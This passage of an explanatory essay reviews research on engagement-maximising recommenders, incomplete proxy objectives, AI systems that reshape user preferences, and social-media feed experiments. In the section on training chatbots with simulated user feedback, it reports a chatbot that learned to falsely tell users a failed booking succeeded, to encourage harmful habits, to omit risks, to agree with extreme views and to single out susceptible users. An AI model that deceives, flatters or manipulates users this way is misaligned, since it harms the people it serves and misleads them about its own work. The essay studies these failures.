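Her reflective part can foresee all this on average. If the expected utility of a visit is negative, she doesn't open the app, and both quantities are zero.

Now let W = 1, v = 2 and q = 0.9, and suppose that the platform tries out more and more moreish videos.

| Moreishness p | Videos per session | Utility of a visit |
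|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 10/11 (about 0.91) | 20 | 0 |
| Above 10/11 | 0 | 0 (she quits) |

Session length doubles while her utility falls from 10 to nothing. Kleinberg and colleagues prove in Proposition 3.1 that this is no accident of the numbers. When only p varies, the value of p that makes sessions longest always leaves the user with a utility of exactly zero. As long as she still gains something from visiting, a slightly higher p lengthens her sessions, so a platform that maximises length has no reason to stop. It stops at

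p = 1 − W / ((v − W)/(1 − q) + W)

which is 10/11 here. If it overshoots, its data will show engagement that climbed steadily and then vanished, because she went cold turkey.

A utility of zero means that the visit was worth as much to her as whatever she would have done instead, so the model already compares the app with having no app. At every p between 0 and 10/11 the app still helps her, but not as much as a less moreish feed would. At 10/11 she gets no benefit. In this model the app never does harm on average, because someone who expects harm stays away.

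That depends on her knowing what her visits are worth. Suppose p is 0.95 but she believes it is 0.8. She expects a utility of 6, but on average she watches 19 videos too many and ends up 9 worse off than if she had not visited. Kleinberg and colleagues also mention videos that friends send through other apps, which can draw her in before she has reflected on whether to visit.

One can object that the model assumes its conclusion by giving the unwanted videos no value, since on Heathwood's view any enjoyment she takes in them counts. If each unwanted video were worth half as much to her as the alternative, she would lose 0.5 on each instead of 1, and her utility at p = 10/11 would be 5. If each were worth more than the alternative, watching longer would be good for her, whatever her reflective part thinks. The result therefore depends on people watching past the point where they have something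 better to do, though they may still enjoy what they watch.

The model's sharp line between wanting more and having had enough matters less. Kleinberg and colleagues also analyse a version in which each further video is worth a fixed fraction of the one before, and users behave in much the same way.

### When longer sessions are good for the user

Suppose the platform instead makes its videos better, so that v rises from 2 to 2.05 and q from 0.9 to 0.95, with p at zero. Sessions again double from 10 videos to 20, but now her utility rises from 10 to 21. Sessions are equally long with p at 10/11, when her utility is zero, so the platform can't tell from session length alone which has happened.

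Most real changes probably mix the two. A funnier video may be both harder to leave and more worth watching. Kleinberg and colleagues represent this by letting v rise with p, so that v = v₀ + αp, where v₀ is the value at p = 0 and α says how much value comes with extra moreishness. In Proposition 3.2 they find that utility is highest at

p = 1 − √(W(1 − q)/α)

provided that α is greater than W(1 − q). If α is smaller than that, p = 0 is best for the user. Session length, by contrast, is still greatest where utility is zero.

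With the earlier numbers and α = 0.9, her utility rises from 10 to 14 as p goes from zero to two thirds, and her sessions lengthen from 10 videos to 12. Up to that point the platform is right to follow session length. If it keeps doing so, sessions reach about 28.5 videos when p is roughly 0.95, and her utility falls to zero. A company could therefore have years of sound evidence that engagement and satisfaction rise together, and still harm users the next time it increases engagement.

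Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the most engaging content is not the best content for users, it is either more moreish or has a longer span and a lower value. The second possibility requires no weakness of will. Suppose a man wants to mend a dripping tap. One series of videos has v = 3 and q = 0.8, so he watches five on average and gains 10. Another spreads the same advice over more videos, with v = 1.5 and q = 0.9, so he watches ten on average and gains 5. Neither series hooks him, but a platform that maximises session length will recommend the second.

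By the same reasoning, maximising engagement comes close to maximising utility if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. Kleinberg and colleagues compare such content to salad, which a host can safely keep refilling. For example, if p never exceeds 0.05, v always lies within 0.1 of 2, and the best feed for the user keeps her watching for ten videos, their bound implies that she loses at most about 2.1 out of roughly 10.

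Giving users more choice doesn't reliably help them. A longer menu of thumbnails gives a user's reflective part something better to pick, but it is also more likely to include something that tempts the impulsive part. If each thumbnail has an independent one in five chance of tempting the impulsive part, a menu of five will include at least one that does about 67% of the time. In Kleinberg and colleagues' calculations, the menu that maximises engagement tends to be longer than the one that is best for users, although they also construct a case where it is shorter.

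### What happens to the goods that a proxy leaves out

The woman with the video app ends up worse off because she acts on impulse, against her own wishes. People who aren't impulsive can also end up worse off when the company's measure covers only some of what they care about. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study this case in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*.

In their model, people care about several attributes of the world, and their utility rises with each one. Resources are limited, so not every combination of attributes is possible, and each attribute has a minimum level. A designer gives an AI system a proxy that includes only some of the attributes. The system then changes the world step by step to raise the proxy as far as possible.

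Theorem 1 applies to any continuous proxy that rises with every attribute it includes and leaves out at least one. If the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value. If one were any higher, the system could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an included attribute. That would raise the proxy, so the state would not be final.

The same thing happens when a chatbot has 300 words to answer the man who quarrelled with his sister and the reward model scores only warmth and clarity. Any sentence about his sister's week takes space from another warm sentence, so the highest-scoring answer contains no sentences about her.

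Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that this may not be a bad outcome, since people may lose little when an attribute reaches its floor. Theorem 2 gives the condition under which optimising an incomplete proxy can make people worse off without limit. The condition is that, for every level of utility u, the possible states that give people at least u form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, if you push the world far enough in any direction, it becomes either impossible or undesirable. This condition holds if and only if, for any incomplete proxy, any omitted attribute and any level of utility, however low, optimisation eventually takes people down to that level or below it, as long as the omitted attribute's floor is low enough.

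A small example shows why the floor matters. Suppose people care about two attributes, a and c, which both start at 0. Their utility is a + c, resources limit eᵃ + eᶜ to at most 2, and the proxy is a alone. a can never exceed about 0.69, however far c falls. If the floor for c is −1, the system ends with a at about 0.49 and utility at about −0.51. If the floor is −10, a reaches about 0.69 and utility falls to about −9.3. With the lower floor, the system gives up nine more units of c for an extra 0.2 of a, because c doesn't appear in its objective. If giving up one unit of c always added exactly one unit to a, the condition would fail, and the system could keep trading c for a forever without making anyone worse off.

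Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a recommender system whose designer cares about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing. Utility is the sum of these four attributes. Users' attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the attributes can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and community wellbeing is extremely hard to measure, so the designer includes only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. Suppose that no attribute can fall below zero and that the feed starts in chronological order, with plenty of diversity and a healthy community.

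| State of the feed | Ad revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Community wellbeing | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best for utility | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Late | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The proxy improves in every row. Utility also improves at first, because the feed starts with little of the two attributes in the proxy and raising them takes little from the others. Raising revenue from 1 to 2, for example, lowers community wellbeing only from 7 to about 6.8. Near the end, lowering community wellbeing from 1 to 0 raises revenue only from 7 to about 7.07. Between the last two rows, the proxy gains 1% and utility loses more than a tenth. Any other choice of two attributes for the proxy would also end at 14.14.

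The total includes ad revenue, which is not part of any user's wellbeing. The other three attributes add up to 15, 15, 9 and 7.07, so everyone except the company is no better off in the second row than at the start, and much worse off after that. A designer who stopped at the peak of total utility would already have passed the best point for users.

These losses are relative to a chronological feed. The example doesn't settle whether people are better off with the optimised feed than with no feed at all. In the terms used for the brother's quarrel, it shows a forgone benefit, and harm only if people would have been better off with no feed than in the final state.

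### How a system can avoid the loss

Theorem 1 assumes that the system can always increase an included attribute by reducing an omitted one. Sometimes, though, the two rise together. If a cooking app counts the dishes that its users make without help, teaching them to cook may be the only way to raise the count. An omitted good, such as their pleasure in being able to feed friends, then rises too. This happens in Kleinberg and colleagues' model when span and value increase together. A stronger optimiser may still find a way to raise the count without teaching anyone to cook that a weaker one missed, such as suggesting only dishes that need almost no skill, like toast.

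A company can also optimise less. Stopping the recommender at the second row of the table would have produced a gain of 4 over the start. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves a general result of this kind, called Goldilocks' law. The system starts with the best behaviour available without information about people's preferences or the world, and incurs a penalty for departing from it. However little information the designer can convey about people's real preferences, there is a proxy within that limit, and a strength of optimisation, with which the system does better than it did at the start. The result requires only that some of the equally promising starting behaviours can turn out better than others. Chatbot developers often use a similar penalty during training to keep the model close to its earlier, text-continuing version.

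Marklund and colleagues also prove that a highly capable system pursuing a fixed proxy without such a limit will do worse than at the start, unless the proxy contains a prohibitive amount of information about what people want. They regard this as a formal version of Goodhart's law. The proof relies on the strong assumption that learning how people feel about one outcome reveals nothing about how they feel about any other. Even if a system could generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, they argue, the amount of information needed would still be enormous. But human preferences have more structure than that. For example, someone who resents flattery about her novel will probably resent it about her business plan too. The theorem also concerns catastrophe, not smaller harms such as an evening wasted on videos. For ordinary products, the more useful lesson is that a moderate amount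 of optimisation can help even when the proxy is poor. But it is hard to tell from the proxy how much is moderate, because the proxy keeps rising after the benefit to people has peaked.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two further remedies. The first is for the system to hold every omitted attribute constant, so that any rise in a suitable proxy is a real gain. In the recommender example, this prevents the loss but also the benefit. Keeping diversity and community wellbeing at 7 each takes a total of 98 of the 100 units of resources, so the feed has to stay as it was.

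The other remedy is to keep changing the proxy. This doesn't help against a system that behaves as badly as the rules allow, since it could ruin an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in an included one. The only safe instruction would be to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient system, which lowers omitted attributes only as far as it must to raise the included ones. Under Theorem 3, if the designer includes the attributes that would add the most utility per unit of resources, small increases in the proxy are guaranteed to increase utility. The designer has to revise the list of attributes as the world changes, and the system must not move faster than the designer can react.

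For the chronological feed, the designer should start with revenue and engagement quality, and stop once all four attributes reach 5, because none then deserves priority. Combining both remedies is even better, because it leads to the best possible state from any start. At each step, the designer optimises only the most and the least deserving attributes and holds the rest constant. Optimising revenue and diversity first would take the feed from (1, 1, 7, 7) to (5, 1, 5, 7), with a utility of 18. Optimising engagement quality and community wellbeing would then take it to (5, 5, 5, 5).

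The designer has to track diversity and community wellbeing to decide when to change the proxy, but left them out of the proxy because they were hard to measure. A rough, occasional measurement might be enough for that decision, even if it is far too sparse to train on.

### Proxies that leave nothing out

Even a proxy that includes everything people care about can fail badly, because it may trade those things off at the wrong rates. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* for proxies that include every attribute in a simplified form. They were taking up a suggestion from Neth, who objected that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider only proxies that ignore some attributes.

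Their Theorem 6.1 assumes that the attributes can't grow or shrink without limit. Suppose people place a low value, η or below, on at least one efficient state, meaning a state in which no attribute can rise unless another falls. Then some proxy that rises with every attribute will lead a powerful enough optimiser to a state they value at η or below; otherwise, no such proxy will.

In the recommender example, (10, 0, 0, 0) is an efficient state with a utility of only 10. A proxy that covers all four attributes can therefore do worse than the one that covered two, which ended at 14.14. For example, if a weighted sum gives ad revenue 100 times the weight of each other attribute, the feed ends near (10, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), with a utility of about 10.3. A ranking formula may therefore be poor even if it includes every kind of good and bad reaction.

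Smaller mistakes do much less harm. If ad revenue gets only twice the weight of the other attributes, the feed ends at a utility of about 18.9 out of a possible 20. No proxy that rises with all four attributes can drive this feed to its worst state, in which they are all at zero. Cross and colleagues show that total failure of that kind requires a state that is neither better nor worse in every respect than any other, a condition they call possible but not very natural.

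A designer might simply test how often the proxy agrees with people. Suppose that a chatbot can give 1,000 answers to a question and that people consider none of them perfect. A reward model might score 999 correctly but give the worst one the top score. It would be 99.9% accurate, yet a system that always chose the highest-scoring answer would choose the worst. Theorem 4.1 establishes that one misjudged option is always enough to cause this in such a case. If people regard many options as perfect, the proxy has to misjudge all of those as well. With 99 perfect answers among the 1,000, a proxy that leads to the worst answer must be wrong about at least 100. When the possible states form a continuum, however, no degree of agreement short of perfection rules out failure, because a proxy can match people's values almost everywhere and still have a narrow spike at the worst point.

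These proofs show that bad proxies exist, but Cross and colleagues say they have not shown such proxies to be likely. They describe the proxy with the spike as "not particularly natural". Estimating the risk would require knowing which errors training tends to produce. Errors scattered at random over a thousand answers would rarely give the worst answer the highest score. But if raters consistently prefer agreement to accuracy, a system that searches for the highest score will find their errors quickly.

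## What if the system changes what people want?

The woman with the video app wanted the same things at the end of her evening as at the beginning. Over months, though, a feed or a chatbot can change what its users want. A company can then raise satisfaction by giving people more of what they want or by leading them to want what it can easily supply.

Suppose a reader of a news app likes investigative journalism, but the app has only about one good piece a day. It also has hundreds of celebrity stories, which bore her. If she would come to like them within a few weeks, showing them to her loses a few clicks now and gains many later. An algorithm that learns by trial and error which sequences of recommendations bring the most clicks over several months may settle on this one without anyone at the company planning it, because clicks count the same whether a sequence matches her taste or changes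 it. Elster's fox adjusted his own preferences to what he could reach, but here the algorithm adjusts the reader's. She ends up enjoying much more of what the app offers, and her ratings accurately reflect that.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that changes what its user wants. Alice has health problems and asks the assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. But its developers trained it to maximise her later satisfaction, and soothing her worries achieves this better than urging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating fast food without guilt and is truly satisfied, though her earlier self would have been horrified. This outcome is harder to criticise than one where someone can't stop watching videos, because Alice endorses it.

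### A model with changing preferences

Engineers usually model a system that acts repeatedly as a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state s, the system takes an action a, and the world moves to a new state s′. A fixed reward function R(s, a, s′) gives the value of each step.

Carroll and colleagues add the person's cognitive state, θ, which covers anything that affects how she evaluates events, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Their dynamic reward Markov decision process has five parts:

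- S is the set of possible states of the world.
- Θ is the set of possible cognitive states.
- A is the set of actions the system can take.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that the world moves to s′ and the person to θ′ after action a.
- R_θ(s, a, s′) is the value of a step according to cognitive state θ, with one such function for every θ.

The system's actions can therefore change the person as well as the world. Each reward function also assigns a value to every step, including steps when the person is in a different cognitive state. Alice's original and new preferences assign different values to her later meals. The model doesn't specify which value to use, so a developer has to choose. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous when no policy (a rule for choosing actions) is best under every reward function the person could come to have.

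### Which of a person's preferences should count?

One of their examples comes from Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though being one would not make him happy. He will pursue it only if his AI assistant urges him to, and once he is a poet, he dislikes it.

Here is a simplified version with invented numbers. Before each of three years, the assistant decides whether to urge Derek to be a poet. If it does, he spends that year as an unhappy poet. Otherwise, he does something else that year and has his old ambition. Ambitious Derek values each year of poetry at 10, unhappy Derek values it at −10, and both value any other year at 0.

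| What the assistant does | Total by his initial preferences | Total by his preferences in each year | Total by his final preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never urges him | 0 | **0** | 0 |
| Urges him every year | **30** | −30 | −30 |
| Urges him for two years, then stops | 20 | −20 | **20** |

The assistant should always urge him to write if it goes by his initial preferences, and never if it goes by the preferences he has in each year. If it goes by his final preferences, it should keep him writing for two miserable years and then let him stop, because his ambition then returns and he is glad to have been a poet. Carroll and colleagues' own version leads to the same three policies.

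Judging each moment by the preferences of that moment works well for Derek, but it fails for Bob. A recommender can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turn him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which returns him to his ordinary views. Ordinary Bob values a step without conspiracy theories at 10 and a step with them at −100. Converted Bob values a step with them at 100 and a step without them at −100. Over two steps, converting him gives a total of −100 + 100 = 0, and doing nothing gives 20. Over three steps, converting him gives 100 and doing nothing gives 30, so by this standard the recommender should convert him.

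Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for situations with two reward functions and a one-way change between them. If the system can achieve a higher average reward after the change than it ever could without it, then over a long enough period every optimal policy causes the change. The initial loss of reward occurs only once, so the recurring gain eventually outweighs it.

Making a system plan less far ahead can prevent this kind of influence, but it encourages other kinds. Clickbait, for example, gets a click now but lowers the user's trust in the recommendations later. A system that considers only the next step will serve it, but planning further ahead may prevent this. YouTube explored longer planning periods partly for this reason.

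Some of what developers already do loosely resembles these standards. Training a recommender to maximise clicks over time means scoring each step by the user's preferences at that step. Raters compare a chatbot's answers after reading them, when an answer may already have flattered or persuaded them, so their choices are closer to final preferences. Developers use initial preferences if they learn a reward model once and then use it to train a chatbot for long conversations. If they learned it from a therapy client who endorsed unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot might keep encouraging those patterns when he would otherwise have begun to question them.

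Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards and find a fault in each.

| Preferences that count | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Initial | The assistant makes Derek a poet for good. If Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the recommender keeps him one. |
| Those of each moment | The recommender converts Bob if it plans at least three steps ahead. |
| Final | The recommender converts Bob even if there is only one step, since he approves afterwards. |
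| Those the person would have had without the system | The assistant still pushes Derek into poetry, and the standard gives no credit for helping someone's preferences improve. |
| Those of each moment, but the system may not alter how preferences develop | In most of the examples, the system can only do nothing. |
| Current, looking one step ahead | The recommender serves clickbait. |
| One set that somebody selects as correct | Somebody has to select it, and pursuing it can still change the person, as with Derek. |
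| All, with each rating the result at least as highly as doing nothing | The system can often only do nothing. |

Someone who judges each moment by the preferences held at that moment could still argue that, if Bob's numbers are right, converting him is best for him. This argument requires adding up values over time and comparing ordinary Bob's numbers with converted Bob's, and philosophers dispute both steps. The addition also resembles the one that implied Parfit's addict was better off. Parfit's remedy was to consider what a person prefers for his life as a whole, but ordinary Bob and converted Bob would probably disagree about that too.

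The examples are tiny, and they prove only that each standard can fail, not that it usually does. Carroll and colleagues also assume that the developer knows exactly what the person would prefer in every cognitive state. In practice the developer would not know this, which makes the choice even harder. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic because people manage to help one another acceptably without solving this problem.

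### Training chatbots on simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when a chatbot learns from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that Meta had already trained to behave safely, and used other language models to play the users. In each round, the chatbot talked to many simulated users, who rated the conversations. The researchers then trained it to make answers like the best-rated ones more likely and those like the worst-rated ones less likely. They repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

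They used four settings, and harmful behaviour appeared in all of them, within a few rounds:

- Some users wanted support for a harmful habit, and the chatbot learned to encourage it.
- Some wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed where they couldn't see it. The chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded.
- Some were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, and many more of them went ahead.
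- Some asked political questions, and the chatbot learned to agree strongly with even the most extreme opinions.

At first every simulated user rewarded such answers, which is unrealistic because many real people with harmful habits would value honest advice. The researchers therefore repeated the harmful-habits experiment with a mixed population. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to recognise them from details of their background and encouraged their habits, while it advised the rest appropriately. The susceptible users' descriptions hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the result held without these hints.

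The researchers tried two remedies. Adding examples of safe behaviour had little effect, even when these made up three quarters of the training data. Having another language model discard harmful conversations before training often helped, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. In the booking setting, for example, the chatbot stopped lying about the booking and learned to talk users out of making one. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often showed no change after the harmful training. The safety examples even improved the test results of a chatbot that still encouraged harmful habits.

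Williams and colleagues had a trained chatbot write out its reasoning before it answered, and it nearly always justified harmful answers by appealing to the user's wellbeing. Such reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at an answer, but the finding still means that a chatbot's stated concern for a user is poor evidence that it is helping her.

These experiments show what training on ratings can produce, but they can't show that anyone was worse off, because the users were simulated. In most settings, the chatbot also didn't need to change users' preferences, because it could exploit what they already wanted or couldn't see. The undecided users are the closest to Bob, but the researchers made the harmful choice lead to a pleasant experience and better ratings, which they concede is unrealistic.

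The result with 2% of users is the most worrying because it could hold even if typical users don't behave like the simulated ones, as long as a few people reward answers that harm them and the chatbot can identify those people. The researchers also found harmful behaviour after similar training of Google's Gemma 2 models, which are up to three times as large. But companies such as OpenAI combine users' ratings with other signals, and the experiments don't show how well a full set of signals would protect people.

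### What separates influence from education?

Teachers and therapists also change what people want, often at their request. Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on the couch. Her AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, which she doesn't want now but will be glad of once she has more energy. Tired Diana values a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10, while energetic Diana values a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100. These are the same numbers as Bob's. Many people would approve of nudging Diana but not of converting Bob, yet any formula that depends only on these numbers must treat the two cases the same. Allowing the system to do only what no version of the person would object to would protect Bob, but it would also prevent the trainer from nudging Diana.

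People often have no settled preference for a system to respect. This weakens the possible reply that the trainer should leave Diana alone too, out of respect for her present wishes. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, draw on research in psychology and economics to argue that people partly construct their preferences in interaction. For example, more people favour a medical treatment when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, although the probabilities are identical. A chatbot that explains the treatment has to use some wording, so it will influence them whichever wording it uses.

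Kanwal and Tran therefore try to govern influence, not to eliminate it. They propose that a system should promote a person's wellbeing only within these limits:

- **Coherence:** it should not create too much conflict between her immediate wants, her goals, her sense of who she is and her values.
- **Reflective endorsement:** looking back, she should not strongly wish that things had gone some other way that was readily available.
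- **Bounded influence:** her preferences should not move too far or too fast from where they would have been under some baseline.
- **Epistemic integrity:** on average, it should not increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape her preferences.
- **Empowerment:** the less certain it is what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

Bounded influence has a simple mathematical form. Let d(t) be the distance at time t between her expected preferences with the system and her expected preferences under the baseline. Then

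d(0) + d(1) + … + d(T) ≤ B, and d(t) ≤ δ at every t

where B limits the total influence and δ limits it at any one time.

The limit on factual errors can distinguish Bob's case from Diana's if the conspiracy theories are false and the trainer is honest about exercise. It also helps with the man who quarrelled with his sister. A question about her week might change what he wants as much as a flattering answer would, but by prompting him to find out something true. The news reader is a harder case, because an app could give her a taste for gossip using only true stories.

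Reflective endorsement helps less than one might expect, because Kanwal and Tran judge it by the person's preferences at the end of the period. By then, Bob approves of his conversion and Alice approves of her fast food.

Bounded influence depends heavily on the baseline. Compared with no teaching, a good mathematics tutor may transform a pupil's ambitions, so a strict limit would rule out an AI system that taught equally well. Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing an educational system with a human tutor, which would allow it to change a pupil about as much as a tutor does. They also accept that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate for someone whose existing path involves addiction. They leave open the choice of baseline, the size of the limits and how to measure preferences.

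### When a system shapes the evidence

If a system can change what people want, their choices also become weaker evidence that it is good for them. In *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, Ruan (2026) makes the general claim that when AI can alter how strongly people want something, or which options seem feasible to them, their clicks and purchases do not by themselves show that they benefit. Ruan concludes that engagement should not be the only measure of welfare for a system that adapts to its users.

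Suppose 80% of people would keep using a companion app if it were good for them, and 40% would if it were bad for them. The ratio used earlier to measure the strength of evidence is then 2. If we initially think the app is equally likely to be good or bad for a user, learning that she has stayed should raise the probability that it is good for her from one half to two thirds. Now suppose the app becomes so effective at making people want its company that 90% stay in either case. The ratio falls to 1, and learning that she has stayed leaves the probability at one half.

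But it does not fall below one half. The user's loyalty is no longer evidence that the app helps her, but only a ratio below 1, or other evidence about how people's lives are going, would suggest that the app harms her. Ruan's paper is conceptual and presents no data showing that preference-shaping AI has lowered anyone's welfare. If the app had a weaker influence on what users want, their loyalty would still be some evidence that it helps them. For example, if 85% stayed when the app was good for them and 55% stayed when it was bad, the ratio would be about 1.5.

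One might object that the argument applies equally to parents, friends and advertisers, who shape nearly all of our preferences. A woman who loves opera because a friend kept taking her may be much better off for it. But her friend did not try many ways of changing her taste and keep whichever sold the most tickets. An algorithm that maximises engagement can select changes in people's preferences because they raise engagement, and the company may then cite that engagement as proof that people benefit. Advertisers who track sales do something closer to this, so their sales figures are also weaker evidence of benefit.

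Ruan proposes requiring more evidence as a system's influence grows, including reflective endorsement and independent measures of wellbeing, and making that influence reversible and open to challenge. The independent measures matter most here, because a system that changes people's preferences can also change what they endorse. In a UK trial, for instance, demand for AI companionship rose, which could mean that participants had discovered something good for them or that the chatbot had created a need that it then met.

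## What has ranking by engagement done to users?

Researchers have collected some evidence about social media's effects that is independent of clicks and visits. They have asked people about individual posts, moved them to a different feed for several weeks, and paid them to stop using a platform. People might spend longer on a feed even though they say they don't want its posts, or even though it makes their lives worse. Most studies can detect only one of these two problems.

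### What Twitter users said they wanted

The closest comparison between what people engage with and what they say they want comes from a study of Twitter in February 2023. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) recruited 806 adults in the United States who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each person, and covered the page so that nobody read them in advance. As a baseline, the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. This chronological feed reflects users' decisions about whom to follow, but not Twitter's predictions of what will hold their attention.

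Participants then read both sets of tweets, shuffled together. For each tweet, they reported which emotions the author expressed, how it made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter. If a tweet was political, they also rated its leaning and said whether the author was hostile to the other side and whether they now felt better or worse about each side.

Milli and colleagues give the differences between the feeds in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how much answers varied in the chronological feed. If answers follow a bell curve, a rise of 0.47 SD moves an average answer above about 68% of the others, while a rise of 0.06 SD moves it above only about 52%.

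| Outcome | Engagement ranking compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors | +0.47 SD |
| Partisanship (distance from the political centre) | +0.24 SD |
| Hostility to the other side | +0.24 SD |
| Anger felt by readers | +0.27 SD |
| Happiness felt by readers | +0.12 SD |
| Readers' feelings about the other side | −0.17 SD |
| Readers' feelings about their own side | +0.08 SD |
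| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 SD |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 SD |

Among political tweets alone, the ranking raised the authors' anger by 0.75 SD and the readers' anger by 0.37 SD. Twitter's own experiments found that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement ranking than with the chronological feed. Users' behaviour therefore favoured the ranking, but their stated preferences went against its choice of political tweets. For tweets in general, they slightly preferred the ranking's selection to the chronological feed, so the audit does not show that engagement ranking gives people a feed they don't want overall.

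The readers' anger isn't proof of harm either. Someone may be glad to have learned about an injustice that made her angry, and readers also felt happier with the engagement ranking. Asking readers whether they want to see similar tweets partly addresses this problem, since someone who valued an infuriating tweet could say yes. But people may give the answer that sounds more respectable, which is one reason economists have traditionally trusted behaviour over surveys.

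To check readers' descriptions of the tweets, Milli and colleagues asked GPT-4, a language model, the same questions and found a similar pattern. So the results for anger and hostility do not depend only on how partisan readers interpret a tweet. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems*, by Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi (2023), covers tweets from mid-January to early February 2023, just before that study, and also found that the ranking favoured emotional tweets. The ranking reduced the visibility of tweets that got no likes by about 88%. But the researchers counted likes weeks after the tweets were posted, so some of those tweets may have had no likes because few people saw them.

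The participants in Milli and colleagues' audit were younger than Twitter's users overall and more likely to be Democrats. Each judged about twenty tweets in one sitting, so the audit can't show whether a worse opinion of the other side lasted until the next day. The audit may also understate the ranking's effects, because users tend to follow accounts that the ranking has shown them, and people who post may learn to write what it promotes. Both would make the chronological feed more like the ranked one.

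### The same tweets, ranked by stated preference

Milli and colleagues used the answers to simulate a different feed. They scored each tweet 1 if the user wanted to see tweets like it, 0 if she was indifferent and −1 if she did not, and kept the ten highest-scoring tweets out of about twenty. This feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than the engagement ranking, and more happiness. It was also less partisan and hostile.

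But nearly all of the fall in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. The fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, but attacks on the other side stayed about as common. After reading this selection of tweets, people's feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly from their feelings after reading the engagement-ranked one.

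A feed can therefore get higher ratings from users without becoming better for the people its posts attack. Milli and colleagues contrast their finding with Agan and colleagues' work on Facebook, where ranking by stated preference reduced people's exposure to posts from their own racial or religious group. People may favour their own political side more deliberately than their own race or religion, in which case asking them to reflect won't remove the political bias.

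The simulation had only about twenty tweets to choose from, half of them already picked by engagement ranking. Users might welcome civil tweets from the other side if there were more of them to show. Many tweets also had equal scores, and the first simulation broke these ties at random. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, the feed contained far fewer attacks on the other side and did not show people more tweets from their own side. Nobody has used either feed over time, so it is unknown whether people would keep wanting what they said they wanted.

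### What happens when people change feeds?

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports that these users engaged less and that the political content they saw changed substantially. The researchers looked for effects on polarisation and political attitudes between two weeks and three months after the start, and detected none. Related experiments from the same election limited reshared posts, showed people fewer posts from like-minded sources, or removed political advertisements. These also had no detectable effect on polarisation, according to *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026).

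These results can be consistent with the Twitter audit. A hostile tweet may worsen someone's opinion of the other side for a few minutes without changing the attitude they report two months later. The platforms and years also differed. The 2020 findings are about politics, so they aren't evidence for or against an effect on wellbeing.

Turning off a ranking may also have changed so little because the ranking had already influenced whom people followed. Gauthier and colleagues tested this on X in the summer of 2023. They randomly assigned users to the ranked or the chronological feed, so that some switched in each direction, and paid them to keep that setting for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who completed the study, about three quarters had been using the ranked feed before it began.

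Switching from the chronological feed to the ranked one increased users' engagement by 0.14 SD and moved their views on policy and current events 0.12 SD in a conservative direction. For example, they became more likely to think that the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable. Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect on political views. The ranked feed had led people to follow more conservative activists, and users who turned the ranking off kept following the accounts they had already chosen. Turning ranking off is therefore a poor way to measure what turning it on did. Gauthier and colleagues caution that the minority who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from other users in ways they didn't measure, which could also partly explain why the two switches had different effects.

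Neither switching to the ranked feed nor leaving it significantly affected people's hostility to the other party or their reported wellbeing. On an index where higher scores mean lower wellbeing, the estimated change was 0.033 SD for those who switched to the ranked feed and 0.010 SD for those who left it. Calculated from the published P values, the upper ends of the 95% confidence intervals are about 0.10 SD and 0.05 SD, respectively. A large average loss of wellbeing over the seven weeks is therefore unlikely, but the experiment could have missed a small one.

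The ranked feed got more engagement without making people measurably better off. Whether the political shift was good or bad is a separate question. A person isn't worse off just because their views on Ukraine have changed, though the change may matter a great deal to others.

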